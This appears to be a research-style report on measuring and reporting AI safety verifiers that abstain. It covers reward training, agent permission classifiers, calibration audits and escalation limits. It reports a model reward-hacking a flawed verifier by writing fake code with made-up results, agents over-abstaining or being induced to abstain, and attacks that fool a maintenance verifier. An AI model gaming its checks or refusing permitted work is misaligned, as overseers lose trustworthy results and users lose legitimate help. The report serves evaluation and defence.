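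Scoring undecided attempts as failures keeps the mix even but penalises correct work. How much this matters depends on whether the model can avoid the penalty. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models first learned to stop using the format, then reached about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect verifier. Similarly, a model trained with Xin's checker could learn to reduce its fractions. But if the correct answer is a set and the checker cannot read sets, the model may have no way to earn a reward.

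Wrongly rewarding failures did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", one model learned to write fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse. The outcome depended more on which errors the verifier made than on how many it made at the start. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A single correction for the average error rate can therefore fail, for example when a verifier rejects correct answers more often in some languages than in others (*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, 2026).

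Treating abstentions as failures can also stop learning. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt scores zero, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that accepts an answer only if software can prove it. If no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have failed to translate the problem or find the proof. The system submits the model's most common answer for proof and rewards it if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the system gives that answer a small penalty, because rewarding it could reinforce a shared mistake. It then divides rewards among the other answers, favouring the more popular ones, so that all the rewards add up to zero.

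Suppose five of eight attempts give answer A, two give B and one gives C, and the software cannot prove A. With the penalty setting at 1, each A gets a score of −0.23, each B gets 0.49 and C gets 0.18. The model can keep learning from these scores, but if A was correct and merely hard to prove, they push it away from the correct answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, models trained this way still matched the single-attempt accuracy of models trained on known correct answers.

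Escalation avoids these distortions if the reviewer is reliable. But in the example, 90% of the escalated attempts are hard, so a reviewer's mistakes would mostly affect hard problems. A reviewer who approved 30% of failures would double the apparent success rate on hard attempts, and the false approvals would reward the model for wrong work. If there are too many attempts to review, the developer could review a random sample, such as 100 of the 500 undecided attempts, and count each one five times. This would restore the original mix on average.

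Reviewing only the undecided attempts would miss the verifier's false accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect them. In the paper's experiments, separately checking some responses and using the results to correct training reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

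### Abstaining on purpose

The gaps described so far are accidental, but people can also cause abstention deliberately. Xiao found in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) that outsiders can make AI agents abstain needlessly, and that telling the agents to be more cautious can make this easier. An operator that controls the model can cause abstention more directly.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Openly rejecting them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender has its model report low confidence for them and sends them to a slow, demanding review, where many give up. The lender's records show few rejections and a model that looks cautious.

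Rabanser and colleagues showed that abstention can be caused on purpose by retraining a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. For this group, training pushed the model's confidence towards 60% while keeping the correct prediction slightly more probable than the wrong one. Accuracy remained about 94% for the group and about 92% overall, so an audit that measured only accuracy would not have detected the change.

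The manipulation does affect calibration, because the model is right much more often than its stated confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks calibration without requiring the lender to reveal its model:

1. The auditor supplies a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. The lender commits to a particular model and runs it on these cases. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, shows that the committed model produced the scores but reveals nothing else about it.
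3. The protocol sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
4. The auditor learns only whether the difference in every band is within a limit set in advance.

In the loan example, the manipulation raised the average calibration error from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. In the targeted applicants' band, the error was 11 points, which is much easier to detect. This is why the audit checks each band separately.

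The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but more than five minutes per image for a much larger model that estimates age from faces. At that speed, auditing 1,000 images would take almost four days.

The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. In tests, the manipulation became harder to detect as more of these people were removed from the data. A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent, because many models are poorly calibrated by accident. And a lender could pass the audit by making its model inaccurate for a group, for instance by collecting little data about that group, because the model's low confidence would then be justified.

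## How should abstentions be counted and reported?

Verifier B left 8,400 of 10,000 actions undecided. Its error rate can range from 0.4% to 84.4%, depending on how its developer counts the undecided actions.

### Five ways to count the same results

| What the developer does with the abstentions | Errors on unsafe actions | Errors on safe actions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0 of 60 | 40 of 1,540 (2.6%) | 2.5% |
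| Keeps them in the total, but not as errors | 0 of 200 | 40 of 9,800 (0.4%) | 0.4% |
| Counts them as rejections | 0 of 200 | 8,300 of 9,800 (84.7%) | 83.0% |
| Counts them as accepts | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 9,800 (0.4%) | 1.8% |
| Counts them as errors | 140 of 200 (70%) | 8,300 of 9,800 (84.7%) | 84.4% |

Leaving abstentions out of the total gives the selective risk, which shows how far to trust a verdict from B. Including them in the total but not counting them as errors gives B's wrong verdicts as a share of the whole stream, which B can lower just by abstaining more.

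Counting abstentions as rejections shows the result if the software blocks every undecided action, and counting them as accepts shows the result if it runs every one. Counting them as errors shows how much of the work B does correctly without help, which is 15.6%. This is a fair measure of usefulness, but it scores abstaining on an ambiguous command the same as accepting a dangerous one.

Verifier A never abstains, so its error rate is 3.4% under all five conventions. Verifier B looks better than A under three of them and far worse under the other two. The 1.8% figure is the most misleading. It is the second lowest in the table even though 70% of the unsafe actions run, because unsafe actions make up only 2% of the stream and barely affect an overall rate. Developers should report errors on safe and unsafe cases separately, and use the convention that matches what their software does with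 an undecided case.

### Missing verdicts

A verifier may also return no verdict because it crashed or ran out of time. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave coding tasks to teams of three AI agents: a planner that read the requirements, an executor that wrote the code, and a verifier that approved or rejected the result. A program then ran fixed checks on the work. The researchers tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, which gave 2,025 runs. In 942 of them, the verifier returned no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns.

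In the other 1,083 runs, the verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the checks and rejected 20 of the 305 that passed. The false acceptance rate depends on what happens to the missing verdicts:

| Treatment of the 942 missing verdicts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 384 ÷ 778 | 49.4% |
| Count them as rejections of bad work | 384 ÷ 1,720 | 22.3% |
| Count them as approvals of bad work | 1,326 ÷ 1,720 | 77.1% |
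| Count them as verifier failures, along with all wrong verdicts | 1,346 ÷ 2,025 | 66.5% |

Kim and colleagues publish all of these rates except the 77.1%. The 22.3% is correct only if all 942 submissions were bad, and the pass rates of the 27 teams suggest that nearly all were. The 22.3% applies to a system that holds back any work without a verdict, as Claude Code does when its checker returns nothing. For a system that released such work, the rate would be closer to 77.1%.

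Leaving out missing verdicts also gives some verifiers more weight than others. Each model served as the verifier in 675 runs:

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | Bad submissions approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 (82%) | 36.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 (49%) | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 (29%) | 77.0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini returned the most verdicts and had the lowest false acceptance rate, so it lowers the combined rate. If each model were weighted equally, the combined rate would be 57.8%.

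Reports should list missing verdicts, such as timeouts, in a separate column from abstentions, because combining the two can make an unreliable verifier look cautious. An abstention means the verifier examined a case and could not settle it, whereas a timeout gives no information about the case, and running the verifier again may fix it.

### Deciding which replies are abstentions

Language models often reply without a clear verdict, so evaluators have to decide how to count those replies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open language models follow a scoring rule that tells them to answer only when their chance of being right is above a stated threshold. Moon counted abstentions in two ways. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention based on its content, and a program searched the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For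 one model, RL-Zero General, the abstention rate was 20% by the first method and 1% by the second.

Moon also compared the methods with human labels on 240 replies from a range of models. The language model's grades, which covered correctness as well as abstention, matched the labels on 97.1% of replies, and the program's matched on 83.8%. The program found so few abstentions that Moon could make one of the comparisons for only four of the 12 main models.

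A safety verifier can avoid most of this trouble if its developer makes it return one of three fixed verdicts. But the instruction to do so can change how often it abstains. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", their average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models responded much more to the wording than to the stated risk. A developer should therefore publish the exact prompt and, if the verifier has an adjustable threshold, the abstention rate at several settings.

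### When the true label is unknown

Sometimes a verifier gives a verdict but nobody can establish whether it was right. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six validators that accept or reject AI-written GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). Its separate audit checked each kernel's output, use of forbidden library code and timing. Of 716 kernels, the audit passed 172, failed 397 and could not settle 147. The validators had accepted or rejected all 716, so the uncertainty was in the audit used to judge their verdicts.

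Li and colleagues use "false-accept rate" for the share of accepted kernels that are bad, which is the acceptance risk. On their two main collections, it ranged from 56.1% to 70.8% across the six validators when they counted only kernels with a settled label. They also calculated a lower and an upper limit for each validator by treating all the unsettled kernels it accepted as good, then as bad. The lower limits ranged from 49.2% to 60.3%, and the upper limits from 61.5% to 75.3%.

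One validator, CUDA-Agent, accepted 214 kernels with settled labels, 120 of them bad. The published limits are consistent with another 30 accepted kernels that had no settled label. Its acceptance risk was therefore between 49.2% (120 ÷ 244), if all 30 were good, and 61.5% (150 ÷ 244), if all 30 were bad.

These limits assume the settled labels are correct. Human reviewers, who were more lenient about library code, put the risk among settled kernels at 44.2% to 51.6%, which overlaps only the bottom of the best-case range.

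The same calculation applies to a claim of zero false accepts. If the people labelling B's 1,500 accepted actions could not decide whether ten of them were safe, B's acceptance risk would be between 0% and 0.67%, and its developer could not claim zero false accepts. Those ten actions would not lower B's coverage, because B decided them.

Both kinds of uncertainty appear in another of Li and colleagues' experiments, which used the audit to choose code for release. The audit released a kernel for 62 of 232 tasks (26.7%) and abstained on the rest. Human reviewers had labelled 60 of the released kernels clean and one unsafe, and had not reviewed the last. Unsafe kernels therefore made up 1.6% to 3.2% of releases and were released for 0.4% to 0.9% of all tasks. The six validators released kernels for more tasks (40.1% to 90.5%), but 15.1% to 40.5% of those kernels were unsafe.

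### Averaging over every threshold

Researchers often reduce a risk-coverage curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. However, a verifier that makes many more mistakes can have the smaller area. Suppose two verifiers each judge ten cases. A verifier whose only mistake is its most confident verdict has a larger area than one whose five mistakes are its five least confident verdicts.

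| | One mistake, most confident | Five mistakes, least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Corrected area | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The single mistake counts at every level of coverage. At 10% coverage it is the only decided case, so the selective risk is 100%.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes the correction in the last row. It divides the errors among decided cases by the number of all cases, decided or not, and averages the result over all levels of coverage. For a large test this corrected area, called AUGRC, equals

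(1 − *R*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

where *a* is the accuracy on all cases and *R* is the chance that a random right verdict has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers it.

The verifier with one mistake has the better corrected area, but a developer who needs zero errors should choose the verifier with five. It can decide half of the cases without an error, while the other can decide none. Neither area shows this difference because both average over thresholds that the developer would never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found a similar conflict in one experiment, where a method that did well at 50% to 70% coverage had a favorable area but did worse than the competing method at 80%.

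When a verifier has one fixed setting, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing it with others at equal coverage. To compare A with B, one would raise A's confidence threshold until A decided 16% of cases, as B does, then count each verifier's errors.

### Reporting several rates together

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose three rates for AI agents that take actions:

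- The safety rate is the share of hazardous cases that the agent blocks or pauses.
- The usability rate is the share of safe cases that it completes.
- The informed refusal rate is the share of those blocks and pauses for which it names what is missing, such as the user's approval.

A's safety rate would be 90% and its usability rate 96.7%. B's would be 100% and 15.3%, which shows how much usability B loses to achieve its perfect record. However, the safety rate counts a pause as a full success, so B's 100% includes 140 unsafe actions that someone else still has to stop.

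The informed refusal rate also has a weakness, because it counts any refusal that states a reason, even a wrong one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that checks each action before it runs and gives a reason for every action it blocks, so the software scored 100% by design.

The test also had 120 hazardous cases but only 24 safe ones. With this software, GPT-4o, an older model, completed 22 of the safe cases, or 91.7%, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 73% to 99%. A test this small can still reveal a large effect. With written safety instructions instead of the software, GPT-4o blocked or paused 83.3% of hazardous cases, up from 53.3% without instructions, but completed only one of the 24 safe cases, down from 19.

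None of these rates shows whether an abstention was justified. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 750 questions about hospital records, some of which could not be answered from the records. The over-commitment rate is the share of unanswerable questions to which a system gave a definite answer, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstained. Across 16 AI systems, over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. The most accurate system, GPT-5.5, still gave a definite answer to 38.7% of the unanswerable questions.

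These two rates require an answer key showing when abstaining is correct. Three AI models produced most of this key by majority vote, and they were unanimous on 556 of the 750 questions. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them. For a safety verifier, the right answer also depends on what information it had, since asking the user one question may clarify an ambiguous command.

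Missing verdicts can also distort these rates. Chatrath and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong when they calculate accuracy, but their definitions of over-commitment and over-abstention exclude it, so a system that crashed on every question would score 0% on both.

### Putting a price on errors

Another approach is to set a penalty for errors and calculate a total score. In one version, a correct verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses λ points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score, under which always abstaining earns zero.

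| Points lost per error (λ) | Verifier A | Verifier B | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,320 | 1,520 | 0 |
| 30 | −540 | 360 | 0 |
| 50 | −7,340 | −440 | 0 |

A scores highest when λ is below 27, and B scores highest when λ is between 27 and 39. Above 39, a program that abstains on everything scores higher than both.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applied this kind of score to published results for eight older language models on short factual questions. Always abstaining scored higher than all eight models, whether an error lost 1 point or 2. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 2 also changed the models' ranking. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth, while Claude 3 Sonnet, which had left 75% of the questions unanswered, rose from fourth to first.

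It makes sense that always abstaining wins here, because no model was right on more than half of the questions it attempted. But the result doesn't show which model knows the most. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with abstention rates for each type of problem. Ravikumar also warns against comparing models' calibration without their coverage, since a model may look better calibrated just because it answers only when it is confident.

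Like selective risk, a single penalty for all errors treats false accepts and wrong rejections as equally bad. If each wrong rejection loses 1 point and only false accepts carry a larger penalty, B scores 1,520 however large that penalty is, so always abstaining never beats it. A scores higher than B until the penalty for a false accept exceeds 391 points. The score also gives abstentions no penalty, so the cost of review has to be calculated separately.

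### Medical tests

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for longer. A biopsy may contain too few cells to test, or a result may fall between positive and negative. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of the STARD guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests, notes that for some tests as many as 40% of results have been indeterminate.

Suppose a test is positive for 54 of 100 people with a disease, negative for six and indeterminate for 40. If the researchers leave out the indeterminate results, the test detects 90% of cases. If they count those results as negative, it detects 54%. The higher figure is useful to a patient with a clear result, while the lower one is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the test.

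Under STARD, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results, but they can choose their own method. The 2015 checklist, reproduced in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, lists missing data as a separate item, and a verifier's report should likewise separate abstentions from crashes. Researchers should also state whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance. Publishing a rule has not been enough to make medical studies report inconclusive results consistently.

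### Firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and they may answer "inconclusive". In 2014, the Ames Laboratory in the United States published a test of 218 examiners on cartridge cases:

| True answer | "Same gun" | "Inconclusive" | "Different guns" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
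| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The study reported a false-positive rate of 1.0%, or 22 false positives in all 2,178 comparisons of different guns, including those with inconclusive answers. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology left out the inconclusive answers and got 1.5%. If every inconclusive answer counted as an error, the rate would be 34.8%.

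Defenders of the low error rates argue that examiners who answer "inconclusive" are honestly reporting that the marks are insufficient, and that penalising this answer would push them to guess. The council left these answers out on the grounds that evidence against a defendant usually rests on a definite conclusion, so the error rate among definite conclusions matters most in court.

Critics reply that every comparison in the study had a correct answer. Examiners who know they are being tested can protect their record by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is difficult, and may be less cautious in ordinary work. An inconclusive answer can also harm an innocent suspect, because a finding of "different guns" might have cleared them.

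The examiners answered "inconclusive" in 33.7% of different-gun comparisons but only 1.0% of same-gun comparisons. In this test, an inconclusive answer was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different. Some laboratories restrict when an examiner may rule out a gun, which may explain part of the pattern.

The full table is more informative than either side's preferred rate, because anyone who has the six counts can calculate all three rates and see that the inconclusive answers were concentrated on one side. A verifier's developer can publish the same kind of table.

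### A minimum report for Verifier B

The report below starts with B's counts from the running example. The breakdown by type of action and the review results are new figures, invented to match those totals.

| True label | Accept | Reject | Abstain | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 | 60 | 140 | 0 | 200 |
| Safe | 1,500 | 40 | 8,260 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Not settled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

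The empty row and column belong in the report because they show that B never crashed and that every action has a settled label.

| Measure | Result | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance risk | 0 of 1,500 | Up to 0.20% |
| False acceptance rate | 0 of 200 | Up to 1.5% |
| Safe actions rejected | 40 of 9,800 (0.41%) | 0.29% to 0.56% |
| Coverage | 1,600 of 10,000 (16.0%) | 15.3% to 16.7% |

The limits assume that the actions are independent and that the developer fixed B's prompt and threshold before the test. A report should state both the prompt and the threshold.

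Coverage can vary greatly between types of action, so the report needs a separate line for each:

| Type of action | Actions | Unsafe | Coverage | Accepted, none unsafe | Upper limit on acceptance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 4,000 | 20 | 32.5% | 1,280 | 0.23% |
| Editing files | 3,500 | 40 | 7.1% | 210 | 1.4% |
| Running scripts | 2,000 | 80 | 2.0% | 10 | 26% |
| Changing remote systems | 500 | 60 | 2.0% | 0 | Unknown |

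In this example, 85% of the actions B accepted only read files. Scripts and remote systems account for 70% of the unsafe actions, but B accepted just ten actions of these two types, so its perfect record is almost no evidence about them.

The next table follows the 8,400 escalated actions:

| True label | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer approved | Expired without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
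| Unsafe | 112 | 28 | 0 | 140 |
| Safe | 83 | 8,177 | 0 | 8,260 |

The reviewer catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 86%. The true labels for this rate must come from someone other than the reviewers, because the reviewers' records cannot show what they missed.

The last table gives the result for the whole system, with A for comparison:

| Measure | B's own verdicts | B with reviewers | A without reviewers |
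|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions allowed | 0 of 200 | 28 of 200 (14%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Safe actions blocked | 40 of 9,800 (0.4%) | 123 of 9,800 (1.3%) | 320 of 9,800 (3.3%) |
| Unsafe share of allowed actions | 0 of 1,500 | 28 of 9,705 (0.29%) | 20 of 9,500 (0.21%) |
| Human reviews | 0 | 8,400 | 0 |

A developer with room for only one sentence could write, "B accepted 15% of actions with no false accepts, people reviewed 84%, and the whole system allowed 28 of 200 unsafe actions."

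## How can abstention be limited without letting errors through?

Reporting B's 8,400 abstentions does not reduce their number. An organization could require a verifier to leave no more than 10% of cases undecided, but if the verifier itself stays the same, fewer abstentions mean more false accepts, more false rejections or both.

### Why two limits determine the third

Suppose that another verifier, C, gives each of the 10,000 actions a score from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest). The counts are invented.

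| Score | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5,998 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,492 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

C can tell actions apart only by their scores. If its developer allows at most 10 false accepts, C can accept only the 4s and 5s. If the developer also allows at most 100 false rejections, C can reject only the 1s. It must then abstain on the 1,300 actions that scored 2 or 3. Other pairs of limits work the same way:

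| Limits set by the developer | Best that C can do on the remaining measure |
|---|---|
| 10 false accepts, 100 false rejections | 1,300 abstentions |
| 2 false accepts, 100 false rejections | 3,800 abstentions |
| No false accepts, 100 false rejections | 9,800 abstentions |
| 2 false accepts, 2,500 abstentions | 1,310 false rejections |
| 100 false rejections, 300 abstentions | 40 false accepts |

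Avoiding the last two false accepts takes 6,000 more abstentions, because those two actions have the same score as 5,998 safe ones. If the developer loosened the limits to allow 40 false accepts and 340 false rejections, C could decide every action without abstaining.

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) proves a general version of this result. When each class has its own error limit, a separate probability threshold for each class leaves the fewest ambiguous cases.

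A limit on selective risk also requires a minimum amount of abstention. If a verifier would be wrong on a share μ of all cases, and at most a share α of its verdicts may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of cases, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* Verifier A is wrong on 3.4% of cases, so with a 1% limit it must abstain on at least 2.4%. It could abstain that little only if every abstention removed an error.

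### Three ways to set a limit

A developer can set a penalty for each abstention, cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best rule has the same form for all three approaches and differs only in its cut-off. The verifier ranks cases by the expected loss from its best verdict, decides those below the cut-off and abstains on the rest.

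If all errors are equally bad, C's expected loss is its chance of error. This is about 0.03% for a score of 5, 0.3% for a 4, 3% for a 3, 20% for a 2 and 50% for a 1.

| What the developer sets | Where the cut-off goes | Example for C | Abstentions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price per abstention | Where the expected loss equals the price | An abstention costs a tenth of an error | 500 | 0.42% |
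| A cap on selective risk | Where the average loss among decided cases reaches the cap | At most 1% of verdicts are wrong | 211 | 1% |
| A minimum coverage | Where the share of decided cases reaches the minimum | C decides at least 90% of actions | 1,000 | 0.28% |

When the cut-off falls among cases with the same expected loss, the rule may choose at random which of them to decide. With the 1% cap, C accepts about 289 of the 300 actions that scored 2, even though each has a 20% chance of being unsafe. C still meets the cap because its many easy verdicts keep the average low. A limit that sounds strict therefore lets C accept about 98 of the 200 unsafe actions in total.

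The developer can avoid this by assigning a larger loss to false accepts. Suppose one false accept counts as much as 100 false rejections, and C must decide 90% of actions. C then accepts the 4s and 5s, rejects the 1s and 2s, and leaves all 1,000 of the 3s to reviewers. It makes 10 false accepts and 340 false rejections.

A minimum coverage suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. If the team can review 1,000 of 10,000 daily actions, it needs a verifier that decides the other 9,000. However, a minimum coverage does not guarantee any particular level of risk. A cap on risk suits an organization that can hire more reviewers as needed, and a price on each abstention suits one that can buy reviews individually.

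A limit on errors should be set as a share of the cases the verifier decides. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) instead limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, and a system can lower that share just by abstaining more.

### Training for a chosen coverage

Developers usually train a model to decide every case and add a confidence threshold afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, instead trained a neural network for a particular coverage, the share of cases it decides. They compared the network to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and therefore studies only five topics.

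The network has one output for its prediction and another for whether to decide at all. The main part of its training minimises

selective risk + 32 × (shortfall in coverage)²

The shortfall is the target coverage minus the actual coverage, or zero if the network meets the target. If the target is 80% and the network decides 70% of examples, the penalty is 0.32. An extra output, used only during training, has to make a prediction for every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on the easy examples before it had learned useful features.

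On CIFAR-10 images, this network had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold. At 95% coverage, the rates were 4.16% and 4.55%. The network's actual coverage on new images differed from its target, reaching 77% for a target of 70% and 91% for a target of 95%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by choosing a new threshold on a separate set of images. By their formula, 5,000 images are enough to bring coverage within about two percentage points of the target, with 95% probability. The images need no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the verdicts are right, and this makes a limit on abstention much easier to check than a limit on errors.

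### A limit on unnecessary escalations

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) limited how often a verifier escalates when nothing is wrong. Their verifier protects an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. A separate model uses sensor data to predict how many cycles of use a machine has left, and an attacker could alter the data to make a healthy machine look worn out.

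A machine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The verifier therefore compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same machine. If the prediction breaks either limit by more than a threshold, the verifier abstains and a person decides.

Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated the threshold on complete histories of machines without an attack. For each candidate threshold, they calculated the share of each machine's predictions that the verifier would escalate. They then looked for the lowest threshold that satisfied

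(sum of these shares + 1) ÷ (number of machines + 1) ≤ 5%

This limits the average for new machines of the same kind, though a particular machine may exceed 5%. Because of the added 1, a 5% limit needs at least 19 machines and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

On 100 simulated jet engines, the verifier escalated 2.7% of predictions. It exceeded 5% in several situations that the guarantee does not cover:

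| Situation | Predictions escalated |
|---|---|
| Calibration treats overlapping stretches of data as independent | 14.0% |
| Real metro equipment, with two histories instead of 19 | 7.5% |
| Only predictions made after wear has begun | 8% |
| Simulated change in operating conditions | 4.0% on average, 6.1% in the worst run |
| An attacker tries to cause escalations | 96.1% |

The 14.0% comes from a version that compares each prediction with only the last five it accepted. When the verifier escalates a prediction, it leaves that prediction out of the machine's history. The next predictions are then compared with an outdated history, so one escalation can lead to several more. Calibrating on whole histories reduced the rate for this version to 3.4%.

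A stricter limit on escalations also made attacks easier. The next table uses the same five-prediction version and an idealised attacker who alters the data continuously while staying below the threshold.

| Limit on escalations | Actual escalations without an attack | Healthy cases in which the attacker could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.5% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 86.8% |
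| 1% | 0% | 100% |

For the 1% limit, only 50 machines were available for each calibration. The method could not find a threshold that met the limit, so the verifier never abstained and offered no protection.

Another part of the system compares the agent's decision with a fixed rule. The language model in the experiment often failed to follow the rule, so the whole system escalated 46% of decisions even without an attack. Giving the model one chance to correct its answer reduced escalations to 8%. But under an attack on the sensors, harmful decisions rose from 8% to 12% with the retry. The rule relied on the altered data, so the retry sometimes replaced a cautious inspection with the action the attacker wanted.

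### When a target is out of reach

A calibration method can also report that it cannot meet a target. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) applies this idea to a system that asks a language model the same question several times. Its risk target limits the share of questions for which none of the answers is acceptable.

For each number of attempts, SAFER uses test questions to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of questions for which every attempt fails. It then chooses the smallest number of attempts whose limit is within the target. If even the maximum number is not enough, SAFER treats the target as unreachable and abstains. Suppose the maximum is 20 attempts and the model fails all 20 on 40 of 1,000 test questions. The failure rate is 4%, with an upper limit of about 5%, so SAFER would abstain if the target were 3%.

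An earlier method, TRON, does not account for questions that the model cannot answer within the maximum number of attempts. With a 3% target, one model using TRON failed on more than 6% of new questions. SAFER stayed within its targets in the same comparison, which covered five models and two datasets, but its guarantee requires new questions to resemble the test questions.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested language models on new datasets where their error rates exceeded the target. Thresholds chosen on the old data broke the target in 14 of 16 cases, as did thresholds that adjusted during use. A monitor that received the correct answer after every output certified none of the 16. It still released 65% to 97% of outputs where the target was achievable.

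### Limits during use

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users cannot change either limit, and approving the next action turns auto mode back on. In a run with no way to ask a person, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues, so the limit has no practical effect.

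OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule that interrupts the Codex agent after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A rolling count responds to a high rejection rate, whereas a running total eventually reaches its limit in any long session. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, for example, it will reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

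Some evidence supports letting an agent try again before involving a person. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its rejections. This does not show that three is the right number of attempts. Falling back to a person may make a session less safe, because in Anthropic's study the testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. A user who has just seen three blocks may pay more attention, but the study did not test this.

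A review budget sets how many cases people can judge in a given period. The evidence for adjusting this budget to the backlog comes from Lykouris and Weng's proofs and simulation. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend limiting escalations in their own system and planning for when reviewers are overloaded, but they tested neither. They also suggest treating an unusually high escalation rate as a sign of attack.

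Sending undecided cases to a stronger model first can reduce the number that reach a person. Anthropic's classifier works in a similar way. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage examines only those, using more reasoning rather than a stronger model.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
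| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false rejections but more than doubled the false accepts. To reduce false accepts as well, a developer would have to send some accepted actions to the second stage.

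Random checks of accepted cases can find errors, and the guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues' Selective Strong Verification depends on them, but they are slow to reveal rare errors. If C accepted the 4s and 5s, it would accept 8,500 actions a day, 10 of them unsafe. Checking 5% would take 425 reviews a day and find one unsafe action every two days on average. If unsafe accepts rose tenfold, the checks would find about five a day, so they would reveal a serious failure much sooner than a small one.

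### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to assess job applicants or borrowers, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unusual behavior, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

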